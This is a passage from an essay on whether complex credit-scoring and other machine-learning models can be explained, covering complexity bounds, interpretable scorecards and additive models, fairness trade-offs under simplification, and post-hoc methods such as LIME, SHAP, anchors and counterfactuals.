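Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition, without noticing it, to judge a rule once it has been described to them. For example, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma could see that something was wrong. The records were accurate, but patients with asthma had done better because they had gone to hospital earlier and received faster,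 more focused treatment. Describing the rule was enough in this case because doctors already knew how to judge it. Selbst and Barocas point out that if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, even an expert might have had no explanation for the pattern, and so no basis for keeping or discarding it.

People can also accept an explanation too readily because it fits their intuition. In another well-known case, researchers found that a network for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas admit that they disagreed about which animal was in the snow until they checked, and either version would have convinced them.

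This is a serious weakness for machine learning, because much of its value lies in finding patterns that people would not think of. One employer's data showed that workers who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. When people cannot judge such a pattern by intuition, some scholars would let it stand unless it is obviously wrong, while others would forbid it if it disadvantages a protected group and nobody can explain it. Selbst and Barocas would also look at how the developers built the model and why they made their choices.

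A readable model may therefore still not provide a reason that justifies a refusal. But nonintuitiveness can be temporary. The asthma pattern looked absurd until someone asked how the hospital treated those patients. The answer explained the pattern but did not justify giving them less care. A lender could investigate its residence bands in the same way. Inscrutability is harder to resolve by learning more about borrowers, because it comes from the model's size and structure.

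### A scorecard, an ensemble and a network

Suppose the lender uses 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. A points-based scorecard then needs 21 numbers, one for each fact plus a starting value. The woman can add up the ones that apply to her and see which lowered her score the most.

A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the applicant's debts exceed 10,000 and, if so, whether she has ever missed a payment. A person can trace her path from the first question to the result. An ensemble combines the results of many trees. If it has 500 trees, each six questions deep, a person would have to follow 3,000 questions to trace one applicant and list up to 32,000 end points to describe the whole model. Each question is easy to follow, but nobody can keep track of how all the answers combine to produce the result.

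A neural network passes the 20 facts through layers of intermediate values, and each value is a weighted mixture of all the values in the layer before. Even a small network with two layers of 100 values has 12,301 adjustable numbers. Like Burrell's digit-reading network, it need not use categories that people would recognise.

Larger models are too long to read. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) measure length in bits, or single yes-or-no choices. They estimate that someone reading English day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with a billion adjustable numbers, small by 2026 standards, contains 16 billion bits. They also cite the world record for memorising digits of pi, which is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. The lender's small network comes to about 197,000 bits at 16 bits per number, so the record holder could perhaps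 memorise it but would still not understand it.

### How much a short explanation can hold

When people call a model's complexity irreducible, they may mean that no shorter account of the model exists. Counting shows that some rules are irreducible in this sense. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible profiles. A rule that may approve or refuse each profile independently needs a table with one entry per profile, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. An explanation of *k* bits can single out at most 2^*k* of them. A page of 3,000 characters, at 7 bits each, holds 21,000 bits, so at most one in every 2^1,027,576 rules can have its own one-page explanation. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives the general result that at most 2^(*k*+1) − 1 functions have a description of *k* bits or fewer.

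But nearly all of these rules would be useless to a lender, because they approve and refuse similar people as if at random. Records of 100,000 borrowers would cover fewer than a tenth of the profiles, so a model that also predicts well for the rest must have learned some regularity. The small network is itself a description less than a fifth as long as the table. The counting argument therefore proves that most conceivable rules have no short explanation, but it leaves open whether this is true of any rule that a lender would want to use.

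Rao also proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must disagree with it on at least one input. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a function. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would itself be a program that reproduces the model, so it could not be shorter than the shortest one. The proof does not show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or which ones. A one-page summary of the lender's model might be wrong about only one profile in a million, but the woman might have that profile.

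An explanation meant only for her has less to cover. Rao shows that, for a given length, the best explanation of how a model behaves near one input is at least as accurate as the best explanation of the whole model. Changing one or two of the 20 facts in her file gives 210 other profiles. The lender could print its decision on each in a few pages, and the table would be completely faithful to the network, however complicated. She would learn which small changes would have got her the loan, but nothing about applicants unlike her.

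Suzuki and Wang prove a result about four conditions that cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can interpret, and complete faithfulness to the model. They use shortness as a stand-in for interpretability, because an explanation has to be reasonably short before anyone can understand it. Leaving out minor terms, their inequality is:

average surprise + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the correct outputs

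Surprise is low when the model gave a high probability to what happened. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. If the correct outputs are complex and the model predicts them with low surprise, a completely faithful explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that designers and regulators should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

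This limit is important for systems that write text or draw pictures, but it hardly matters in the loan case. The correct output there is only whether the borrower repaid, and a tiny program can print "yes" or "no", so the right-hand side of the inequality is negligible and the explanation need not be long. Suzuki and Wang's definition requires an explanation to reproduce the model's output, not to give reasons for it. By that definition, "0.40" is a completely faithful explanation of the output for the woman because it gives the probabilities exactly, but it is useless to her. Suzuki and Wang leave to future work both explanations that are only mostly faithful and the time it takes to compute anything.

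### Questions that take too long to answer

A model with a short description can still take a very long time to analyse. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about single decisions, such as how few facts would have to change to reverse a refusal. For decision trees and simple linear models, the time needed to answer that question grows manageably with the size of the model. For neural networks, the problem is NP-complete, so on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method can answer every such question about a neural network quickly.

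How the simpler models rank depends on the question. If the model is linear, a computer can quickly find the smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other facts are. For a decision tree, which people usually consider easy to understand, this problem is also NP-complete.

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to ensembles. They found that computing exact explanations is intractable for large ensembles, even when every tree is tiny. With a small, fixed number of trees, it remains tractable for four of the five types of explanation they studied, but combining as few as two linear models makes these problems intractable. A lender that wants to be able to analyse its model would do better with a few deep trees than with many shallow ones.

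These results concern the worst case as models grow. With 20 facts, a computer can try all 1,048,576 profiles. With 100 facts, there are about 10³⁰ profiles, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. A faster method might still work on the lender's particular model. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures human understanding, and a computer might quickly produce an exact answer that means nothing to the applicant.

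The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram uses "irreducibility" differently. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result faster than by running it step by step. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he argues that training exploits such processes. He thinks training finds complicated computations that happen to do the job rather than constructing a tidy mechanism, much as someone might build a wall by fitting together irregular stones. He adapted very simple grids of cells to perform small tasks, and they succeeded without any mechanism that he could describe in general terms. If he is right, there may be no informative explanation of how some models work.

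Wolfram argues from experiments and analogy, and he has not proved that any lender's model is irreducible. Even if one were, people could find out how it treats any file they choose by running the model, which takes a fraction of a second, though they could not foresee how it would treat everyone.

### Where the complexity comes from

Whether the difficulty is permanent also depends on where the complexity comes from. Some of it may come from the world the model describes. Whether someone repays a loan can depend on illness, redundancy and divorce, and on how these combine with debts and savings. Selbst and Barocas accept that a complex world may require complex models.

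Some of a model's complexity may be unnecessary for its task. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, mentions the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, according to which a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could perform as well if trained alone. The number of adjustable values is therefore a poor guide to how complicated a rule is. If the lender's model takes 20 yes-or-no facts and either approves or refuses, its rule will fit in the table of 1,048,576 entries even if the network has a billion adjustable values.

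The lender also chooses whether to use a complex model. Selbst and Barocas wrote in 2018 that American credit models appeared simpler than Taylor's scorecard and seemed to rely on facts obviously connected to default, such as past payments. They thought this was probably because the law made lenders give reasons. If so, some of the complexity that people treat as unavoidable depends on what the law allows lenders to do.

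Müller separates standard opacity, where experts do not know what a system does, from deep opacity, where they cannot possibly know what it might do. The argument's third premise depends on something like deep opacity and on the claim that a simpler model could not do the job. The formal results come closest to establishing deep opacity when the goal is a complete and exact account of a very large model, but they do not show that a lender needs such a model or that anyone needs such an account.

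### Understanding enough for a purpose

Sarkar thinks explanations may never catch up with the growth of models. An explanation compresses what happened in a model, and people can absorb only so much information, so explanations have to leave out more as models grow. A single page could hold about a ninth of the information in the lender's small network, but only about one part in 760,000 of the information in a model with a billion adjustable numbers.

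He still considers this less of a problem than it seems. Like Zerilli, he argues that people's everyday explanations leave out almost everything and are often good enough. An employee who says she was late because her bus was cancelled tells her manager what he wants to know. But this example favours the argument, because the manager understands how buses make people late and can check whether this one ran. A refused applicant often has neither advantage, so an equally short explanation from the lender may be much less useful to her.

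For some purposes, however, people can get a complete answer without following the calculation. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether having repaid an earlier loan ever counts against an applicant. With 20 facts, a computer can compare all 524,288 pairs of profiles that differ only in that respect and list every case where repayment counts against the applicant. The regulator would then know for certain how the model treats that fact, even though nobody could say how the network combines it with the others. But someone has to think of the question first, and few people would have thought to ask whether asthma protects patients with pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues concluded that a model should be simple enough for experts to inspect the patterns it has found.

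## Would simpler models be as accurate and as fair?

The third premise is that nobody can remove a model's complexity without losing what makes the model useful. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of this idea. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She wanted institutions to stop explaining complex models and instead use models that need no separate explanation. Her claim is strongest for structured data, such as tables whose columns already have a meaning, like income or missed payments. Loan files mostly contain this kind of data.

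### How interpretable models work

A scorecard adds up points and converts the total into a probability. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Three of its five lines each add a point for past arrests of various kinds, one adds a point for people aged 18 to 24, and one subtracts a point for people aged 40 or over. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9 per cent, 1 means 50 per cent, and 4 means 95.3 per cent.

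People have written scorecards by hand since at least 1928, but a computer fitted this one to data. It looked for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise

prediction error + λ × number of facts used.

The number λ is the penalty for each extra line. If the error is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong, and λ is 0.01, an extra line is worth adding only if it cuts that share by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the points must be whole numbers. With 20 facts there are 21²⁰ possible scorecards, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Newer methods rule out large groups of scorecards at once, and Rudin reports that they find the best one, or nearly the best, within minutes for a moderate number of facts.

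Small decision trees pose a similar problem. Older methods, such as CART (1984), choose questions one at a time, taking the best at each step. Suppose that borrowers repay if they have either a mortgage or a car loan but not both, that all others default, and that the four combinations are equally common. Neither question predicts anything alone, so a method that looks one step ahead has no basis for choosing either, although a tree that used both would always be right. Newer methods compare whole trees and, as with scorecards, penalize larger ones.

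In an additive model, each fact has a curve instead of a fixed number of points. *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) defines such a model as a sum of functions of individual features. For a loan it might be

log-odds of repayment = starting value + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debts) + *f*₃(house moves).

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default, so they are zero when the chance of repayment is 0.50 and negative when it is lower. Suppose the woman starts at 0.6, gains 0.3 for her income, and loses 0.9 for her debts and 0.4 for her house moves. Her total is −0.4, which means a 0.40 probability of repayment. The lender can print each curve as a graph, and she can see exactly how much each fact raised or lowered her score. A curve can rise, level off or dip, as the points for time at an address did in Taylor's scorecard. Explainable boosting machines,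 the additive models that appear most often in recent comparisons, learn their curves through many small corrections.

A purely additive model cannot represent how one fact's effect depends on another, as when an irregular income matters only for people with large debts. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of facts, and people can read each term as a grid.

A long model's decisions can still have short explanations. Rudin describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as having a recent missed payment together with a high share of late accounts. The list might have hundreds of entries, but a refused applicant needs to see only the one she met, because that condition alone was enough for a refusal.

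### Evidence from courts and credit

Rudin's main example from criminal justice is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS fitted to records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its rates of false positives and false negatives were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score that needs more than 130 inputs.

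This is limited evidence against complex learned models because, as Rudin notes, COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and people could probably understand it if the company published it. More relevant evidence comes from studies she cites, which found interpretable models and standard machine-learning methods about equally accurate at predicting reoffending, across several definitions of reoffending and many types of crime.

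A short model also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 of every 100 forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with about 3 of every 100 forms with three entries. Objectionable rules are also easier to spot in a short model. The CORELS list predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested, even one with a clean record, but makes no such blanket prediction about women of that age.

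In credit, Rudin points to a 2018 competition in which FICO, a credit-scoring company, told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between interpretable and complex models on those data. Rudin (2025) describes an older case in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO, found that models with anywhere from 27 to 36 facts performed equally well, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. But Rudin also holds that people can handle only about seven items at once, so an applicant could check a scorecard with 27 facts line by line but could hardly keep all of it in mind.

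### Many equally good models

Rudin's explanation for these results relies on model multiplicity, which means that many models can be equally accurate overall but treat particular people differently. Two models that each decide 80 of 100 cases correctly may be wrong about the same 20 people. They may also be wrong about 20 different people each, and then they disagree about 40. One model might give the woman 0.40 and the other 0.55.

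Many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen type that scores within a small tolerance of the best one. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a typical tolerance of 1 to 3 per cent of accuracy. Scholars also use this variety of models to look for less discriminatory ones and to argue for reversing individual refusals, but it matters here because a large set probably contains a simple model.

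We can picture each model as a point in a space, with similar models close together. Simple models are scattered throughout this space, since most complicated curves have a smoother one nearby. A small Rashomon set might fall between the simple models, but a large one probably includes a few. Every model in the set is nearly as accurate as the best, so any simple model in it is too.

The set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical files turn out differently. Suppose a complex model can distinguish borrowers who repay 62 per cent of the time from those who repay 58 per cent. The lender approves both kinds, so a simpler model that merges them makes the same decisions. The difference is also hard to learn, because detecting it reliably would take roughly 2,350 records of each kind. If one kind always repaid and the other never did, a handful of records would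 be enough to detect the difference, and a model that merged them would be much less accurate.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how analysts switch to a simpler type of model because noise makes complex models more likely to fit quirks of the training data. A larger fraction of the models of that simpler type perform close to the best.

By this argument, an accurate simple model probably exists, but this isn't guaranteed, and someone still has to find it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives an exception in which a complicated function determines every outcome without noise. It also matters how much loss of accuracy is acceptable, since one percentage point means 10,000 more mistakes among a million applicants. The amount of noise depends partly on what the lender records. Twenty yes-or-no facts leave much about repayment unexplained,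 but a year of bank transactions might explain more of it and allow a more complex model to predict repayment more accurately than a simple one.

Multiplicity is also a problem for interpretable models. If many scorecards are equally accurate, a lender using one may refuse the woman because of her debts, while a lender using another that gives debts little weight may approve her. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But the woman could not learn from the scorecard why the lender chose it over one that would have approved her.

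### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Complex models for tabular data have improved since Rudin's article. The leading methods at the time included boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Researchers have since developed neural networks pretrained on tables, often large numbers of artificial ones. A lender can give such a network its past records and a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. The lender then has no separate rule to print out, because each prediction depends on both the network and the records.

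*TabArena* (2025) is a regularly updated benchmark of 51 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, it measures performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which for loans would be the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two ratings determines the expected chance that one method beats the other (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026).

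*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 1,676 for its own pretrained network and 1,626 for another, TabPFN-3. Tuned and combined linear models, which are among the simplest interpretable models, are rated about 988, slightly below the 1,000 that the benchmark assigns to a random forest (an ensemble of trees) with default settings. By the usual formula for chess ratings, the 688-point gap means that the *TabAbax* network should beat the linear models on about 98 datasets in 100. Tuned and combined boosted trees scored between 1,446 and 1,532 in an earlier *TabArena* ranking, though ratings from different rankings are only roughly comparable.

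A win can be very small, however, and Elo does not measure its size. *TabArena* therefore also reports *improvability*, the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets. For XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, improvability was 9.1 per cent. If XGBoost had an AUC of 0.80, and so an error of 0.20, an improvement of that size would raise the AUC to about 0.82. The better model would put about two more of every hundred pairs of borrowers in the right order.

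Linear models are also a poor stand-in for the best interpretable ones. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On the 137 datasets that involved predicting a quantity, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas did best, and linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines led only slightly on the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and the results of most methods overlapped heavily. The study did not include boosted trees or pretrained networks, so it can help a lender choose among interpretable models but does not show how much accuracy the lender would lose by using one instead of a more complex model.

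Other comparisons suggest that the loss of accuracy is often small. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines as competitive with XGBoost by AUC on standard datasets, including one on incomes and one on heart disease. The neural network introduced in *XNNTab* (2025), which predicts from readable features, matched XGBoost on two of six datasets and came slightly below it on four. It also beat the older interpretable models on nearly every dataset, so those models must have trailed XGBoost by more on most of the four. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

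In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, "because they can't". If applied to tabular data in general, this claim is hard to reconcile with rankings in which pretrained networks lead by hundreds of points. It may still hold for very noisy outcomes such as loan repayment, where a network could often beat simpler models but only by a tiny margin.

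Benchmarks also keep the data fixed, so they don't measure how much interpretable models help people find and correct problems in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Because her team could read their models, they found errors in the records and false assumptions about how the data was produced, and correcting these improved accuracy significantly.

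### Images and free text

Scorecards don't suit photographs, because they would have to give points to individual pixels, which mean nothing on their own. Rudin (2025) accepts that very complex networks dominate work on images and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in the data. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so fine distinctions are worth learning.

Researchers have tried to make parts of these networks readable. In her earlier article, Rudin describes one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. It might find that the head resembles a typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and it adds up such similarities to reach its answer. The network actually makes its decision from these comparisons, and networks of this kind were about as accurate as the ones their developers started from. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable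 Language Models* takes a similar approach to text. The developers fix a library of concepts before training, and the model must use those concepts to build its output.

These designs make the last stage readable, but they aren't fully interpretable, because a person still can't follow how the network gets from pixels to "similar to this head", or from words to a concept. The third premise is therefore much stronger for a lender that scores applicants' letters than for one that scores their debts and income. The lender that scores letters could limit the problem by using the language model only to fill in columns that the applicant can check, such as "has a job offer", and using a scorecard to make the decision.

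### How simplifying a rule can harm a disadvantaged group

Rudin thinks interpretable models help fairness because people can detect bias in them more easily. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under certain assumptions, for any simplified rule there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and more equitable.

Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply for loans. Strong applicants repay 90 per cent of the time and weak ones 30 per cent. Group A has 70 strong applicants and 30 weak ones, and group B has 30 strong and 70 weak. If the lender can tell who is strong, it gains nothing by knowing an applicant's group, because a strong applicant from B is as likely to repay as one from A.

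Suppose the lender simplifies its rule by dropping the fact that separates strong applicants from weak ones. Everyone then gets the overall average, 0.60. Group membership becomes useful, because A's average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, while B's is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48. With a threshold of 0.50, a lender that takes group into account approves all of A and refuses all of B, including B's 30 strong applicants.

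| What the lender uses | Loans to A | Loans to B | Expected repayments | Expected defaults | Repayments minus defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the applicant is strong | 70 | 30 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Nothing (everyone pooled) | 100 | 100 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Group only | 100 | 0 | 72 | 28 | 44 |

A threshold of 0.50 implies that the lender gains as much on a repaid loan as it loses on a default, so the last column measures profit. Once the lender has pooled everyone, it can raise its profit from 40 to 44 by discriminating against group B, an incentive it didn't have before the pooling.

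Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general result has four main assumptions:

- Once all the relevant facts about a person are known, group membership makes no difference to the chance of success.
- The better a profile is, the higher the ratio of A members to B members who have it. In the example, the ratio is 70 to 30 among strong applicants and 30 to 70 among weak ones.
- A simplified rule sorts people into cells by fixing some facts and ignoring others, gives everyone in a cell the cell's true average, and puts people with different prospects together in at least one cell.
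- No two different sets of people have the same average by coincidence. (Slight changes to the round numbers in the example would satisfy this.)

The lender approves people in order of score. Efficiency is the average success rate of those approved, and equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. One theorem, which generalises the example, is that adding group membership to a simplified rule that ignores it raises efficiency and lowers equity. The other is that every simplified rule has an alternative that is at least as good on both measures however many people the lender approves, and better on both for some numbers of approvals.

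For instance, a lender with money for 100 loans could draw names at random from the pool. It would expect 60 of the loans to be repaid and 50 to go to group B. If it first approved the 30 strong members of B and then drew the other 70 names from everyone left, it would expect about 65 of the loans to be repaid and about 59 to go to group B.

But this better rule treats equally strong people differently, since strong members of A must enter the draw. If the groups are races or sexes, the law may forbid that. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow it partly because a group could also be defined by where people live, which institutions often do take into account. Without such a preference, more detail need not raise equity. A lender that could identify strong applicants would give its 100 loans to the 100 strong ones and expect 90 repayments. Only 30 loans would go to group B, compared with 50 in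 the random draw, though each strong member of B would get a loan for certain instead of having an even chance. Whether that is fairer depends on whether fairness concerns the group's share or what each person is due.

The second assumption also has to hold in full. In another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, group A has a slightly higher average overall (0.1816 against 0.174), but group B has the higher average in both cells of a simplified rule. Adding group membership to that rule improves both efficiency and equity.

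The theorems cover short decision trees and rules that leave out facts. A more general version also covers a scorecard that ignores group membership, if it pools some people with different prospects under the same score and each score equals the true average for the people who receive it. The theorems do not apply to an additive model that uses every recorded fact and gives each profile its own score, because it does not pool people in this way. Complex models pool people too, because they cannot separate applicants who differ only in ways that nobody recorded. The harm Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe comes from missing information, and a lender can reduce that harm by using more facts in a form that people can still read.

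They see a parallel in laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. A field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks grew after such laws took effect, possibly because employers who could no longer see the record relied more on race.

### Is there a three-way trade-off?

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a "trilemma" between fairness, accuracy and explainability, and attribute it to deep structural tensions, not merely to engineering. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's work does not establish a strict trilemma, in which an institution could never have all three. In their first theorem, giving up simplicity can improve both accuracy and equity. If Rudin is right about noisy outcomes, giving up complexity may reduce accuracy only slightly.

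Some real conflicts involve only two of the three aims. Suppose the lender in the example can identify strong applicants and must divide its 100 loans equally between the groups. It would lend to 50 strong members of A, and to 30 strong and 20 weak members of B, and expect 78 repayments instead of 90. Accuracy conflicts with one kind of fairness here, even though anyone could understand the rule.

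Popoola and Sheppard also consider a different kind of fairness. They imagine two applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but counts debt more heavily against one of them. A simpler model can prevent this, because an additive model that leaves out group membership applies the same debt curve to everyone.

Hybrid models, which send some cases to a readable rule and the rest to a complex model, come closer to a three-way conflict between accuracy, readability and fairness. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that accuracy is typically lower when the readable part handles more cases. A lender with such a model would have to decide how much accuracy to give up and who gets the readable decisions. If the readable decisions went mostly to group A, members of group B would more often receive refusals that nobody could explain.

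In a 2018 article, Rudin proposed two rules that would test the trade-off separately for each use. The stricter rule would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender might then have to disclose that its network has an AUC of 0.80 and its best additive model 0.79, and the public could argue about whether one more correctly ordered pair in a hundred justifies a model that the woman cannot read. The lender would still decide how much effort to put into the additive model, and Rudin acknowledges that good interpretable models can take considerable computing power and expertise to build.

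## Do explanations generated after a decision reveal how the model works?

A lender that keeps its complex model can run a second program to explain each score after the model produces it. Computer scientists call this a *post-hoc explanation*. If such explanations are reliable, they undermine the argument's second premise, because people could have understandable reasons without following the calculation. The lender would also lose no accuracy, and many of these programs only need to run the model, not look inside it.

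### How the programs work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. For the woman with the score of 0.40, it would work like this:

1. The program makes thousands of altered copies of her file, replacing some of her facts with substitutes.
2. It runs the lender's model on every copy and records the scores.
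3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from her file and σ is a width that somebody has to choose. Copies that resemble her file count for more.
4. It picks a few facts and fits a linear model to the scores, minimising the total of weight × (lender's score − linear model's score)².
5. It reports the linear model's coefficients as the importance of each fact.

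With 5,000 copies, this took under three seconds on a laptop for an ensemble of 1,000 trees. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully, though the program can measure how well a linear model fits.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed the following year, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average score when the program fixes a set of facts *S* at the woman's values and lets the rest vary as they do among other applicants. If there are *d* facts, the share of fact *i* is

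φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. In words, the program reveals her facts one at a time, notes how much the average score moves when it reveals fact *i*, and averages that movement over every possible order.

Suppose the model uses only income and debt. The average score is 0.60. It is 0.50 with her income known, 0.55 with her debt known and 0.40 with both known.

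| Order | Change when income becomes known | Change when debt becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 to 0.50: −0.10 | 0.50 to 0.40: −0.10 |
| Debt first | 0.55 to 0.40: −0.15 | 0.60 to 0.55: −0.05 |
| Average | −0.125 | −0.075 |

The shares add up to −0.20, which is exactly the gap between the average applicant's score and hers. Twenty facts can be put in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders and grouped into over a million sets, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

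Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each fact a number and add the numbers up, only this one meets three conditions. The shares must account for the whole score, a missing fact must get zero, and a fact's share must not fall if the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much in every combination with other facts. None of these conditions requires a share to predict what would happen if the fact changed. If the woman kept her debts and the program swapped in other applicants' incomes, her average score would rise by 0.15, not 0.125.

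LIME can give different numbers from the same four scores because it gives more weight to copies that are close to her file. If each substitution cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, LIME's coefficients are −0.14 for income and −0.09 for debt. Neither result is wrong, since the two programs summarise the model in different ways.

Both also need something to compare her with. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) gives the example of salary in a loan decision. The model cannot score a person with no salary, so the program has to substitute another salary, and it is unclear which. The choice of comparison can even reverse the sign of a factor's share. Suppose a linear model subtracts 0.02 from the score for every 1,000 of debt, and the woman owes 12,000. Her debt has a SHAP share of −0.08 if she is compared with applicants who owe 8,000 on average, but +0.06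 if they owe 15,000 on average, although the model and her file are the same.

An anchor is a rule whose conditions, when met, usually lead the model to the same result. For example, the lender might tell her that the model refuses 95 per cent of people with incomes below 25,000 and debts above 10,000. The 95 per cent is the rule's *precision*, and the share of all applicants who meet its conditions is its *coverage*. The program starts with an empty rule, adds conditions that fit her file, and tests each version on sampled applicants until the precision is high enough. It gives priority to rules with wide coverage.

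To find a counterfactual, a program searches for a file *c* that gets the desired score *T* and is as close as possible to her file *x*. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a version that minimises

λ(*f*(*c*) − *T*)² + distance between *c* and *x*,

and raises λ until the score is close enough to *T*. With *T* set at 0.50, the search might find the file in which her debts are 2,000 lower. Unlike LIME's coefficients, this is an exact fact about the model, and the EU's Court of Justice has treated such information as potentially useful. But most search programs look for a good answer without proving that it is the closest one.

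### What an explanation rules out

People who receive an explanation usually apply it to other cases. The woman will assume that smaller debts would raise her score, and a regulator may assume that debts count against other applicants too. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, November 2026 version) proposes a minimum test for explanations used this way. The test starts with all the models that the recipient considers possible and eliminates those that would not have given the woman her score of 0.40. An explanation is *informative* if it further narrows down what the remaining models could do on other cases.

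More exactly, suppose we draw some other applicants at random and list every combination of scores that the remaining models could give them. We then remove the models that do not fit the explanation and list the combinations again. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing applicants for whom the second list is shorter. Repeating "0.40" to the woman fails this test. Telling her the slope for each fact passes if she knows that the model is linear, because her score and the slopes then determine the whole model.

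Günther and colleagues prove that the common methods can fail completely when the recipient knows of no limit on the model's complexity:

| Explanation | When it gives no information | When it gives some |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes at her file, which LIME approximates | Differentiable models whose slopes can change arbitrarily fast | Models with known limits on the slopes and on how fast they change |
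| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth, and additive models made from such trees | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with a known maximum depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of any depth, and continuous or differentiable models | Trees with a known maximum depth, or models with a known limit on how fast the score can change, if the lender also gives the counterfactual's score |
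| Closest counterfactual | None of the types of model above | All of them |

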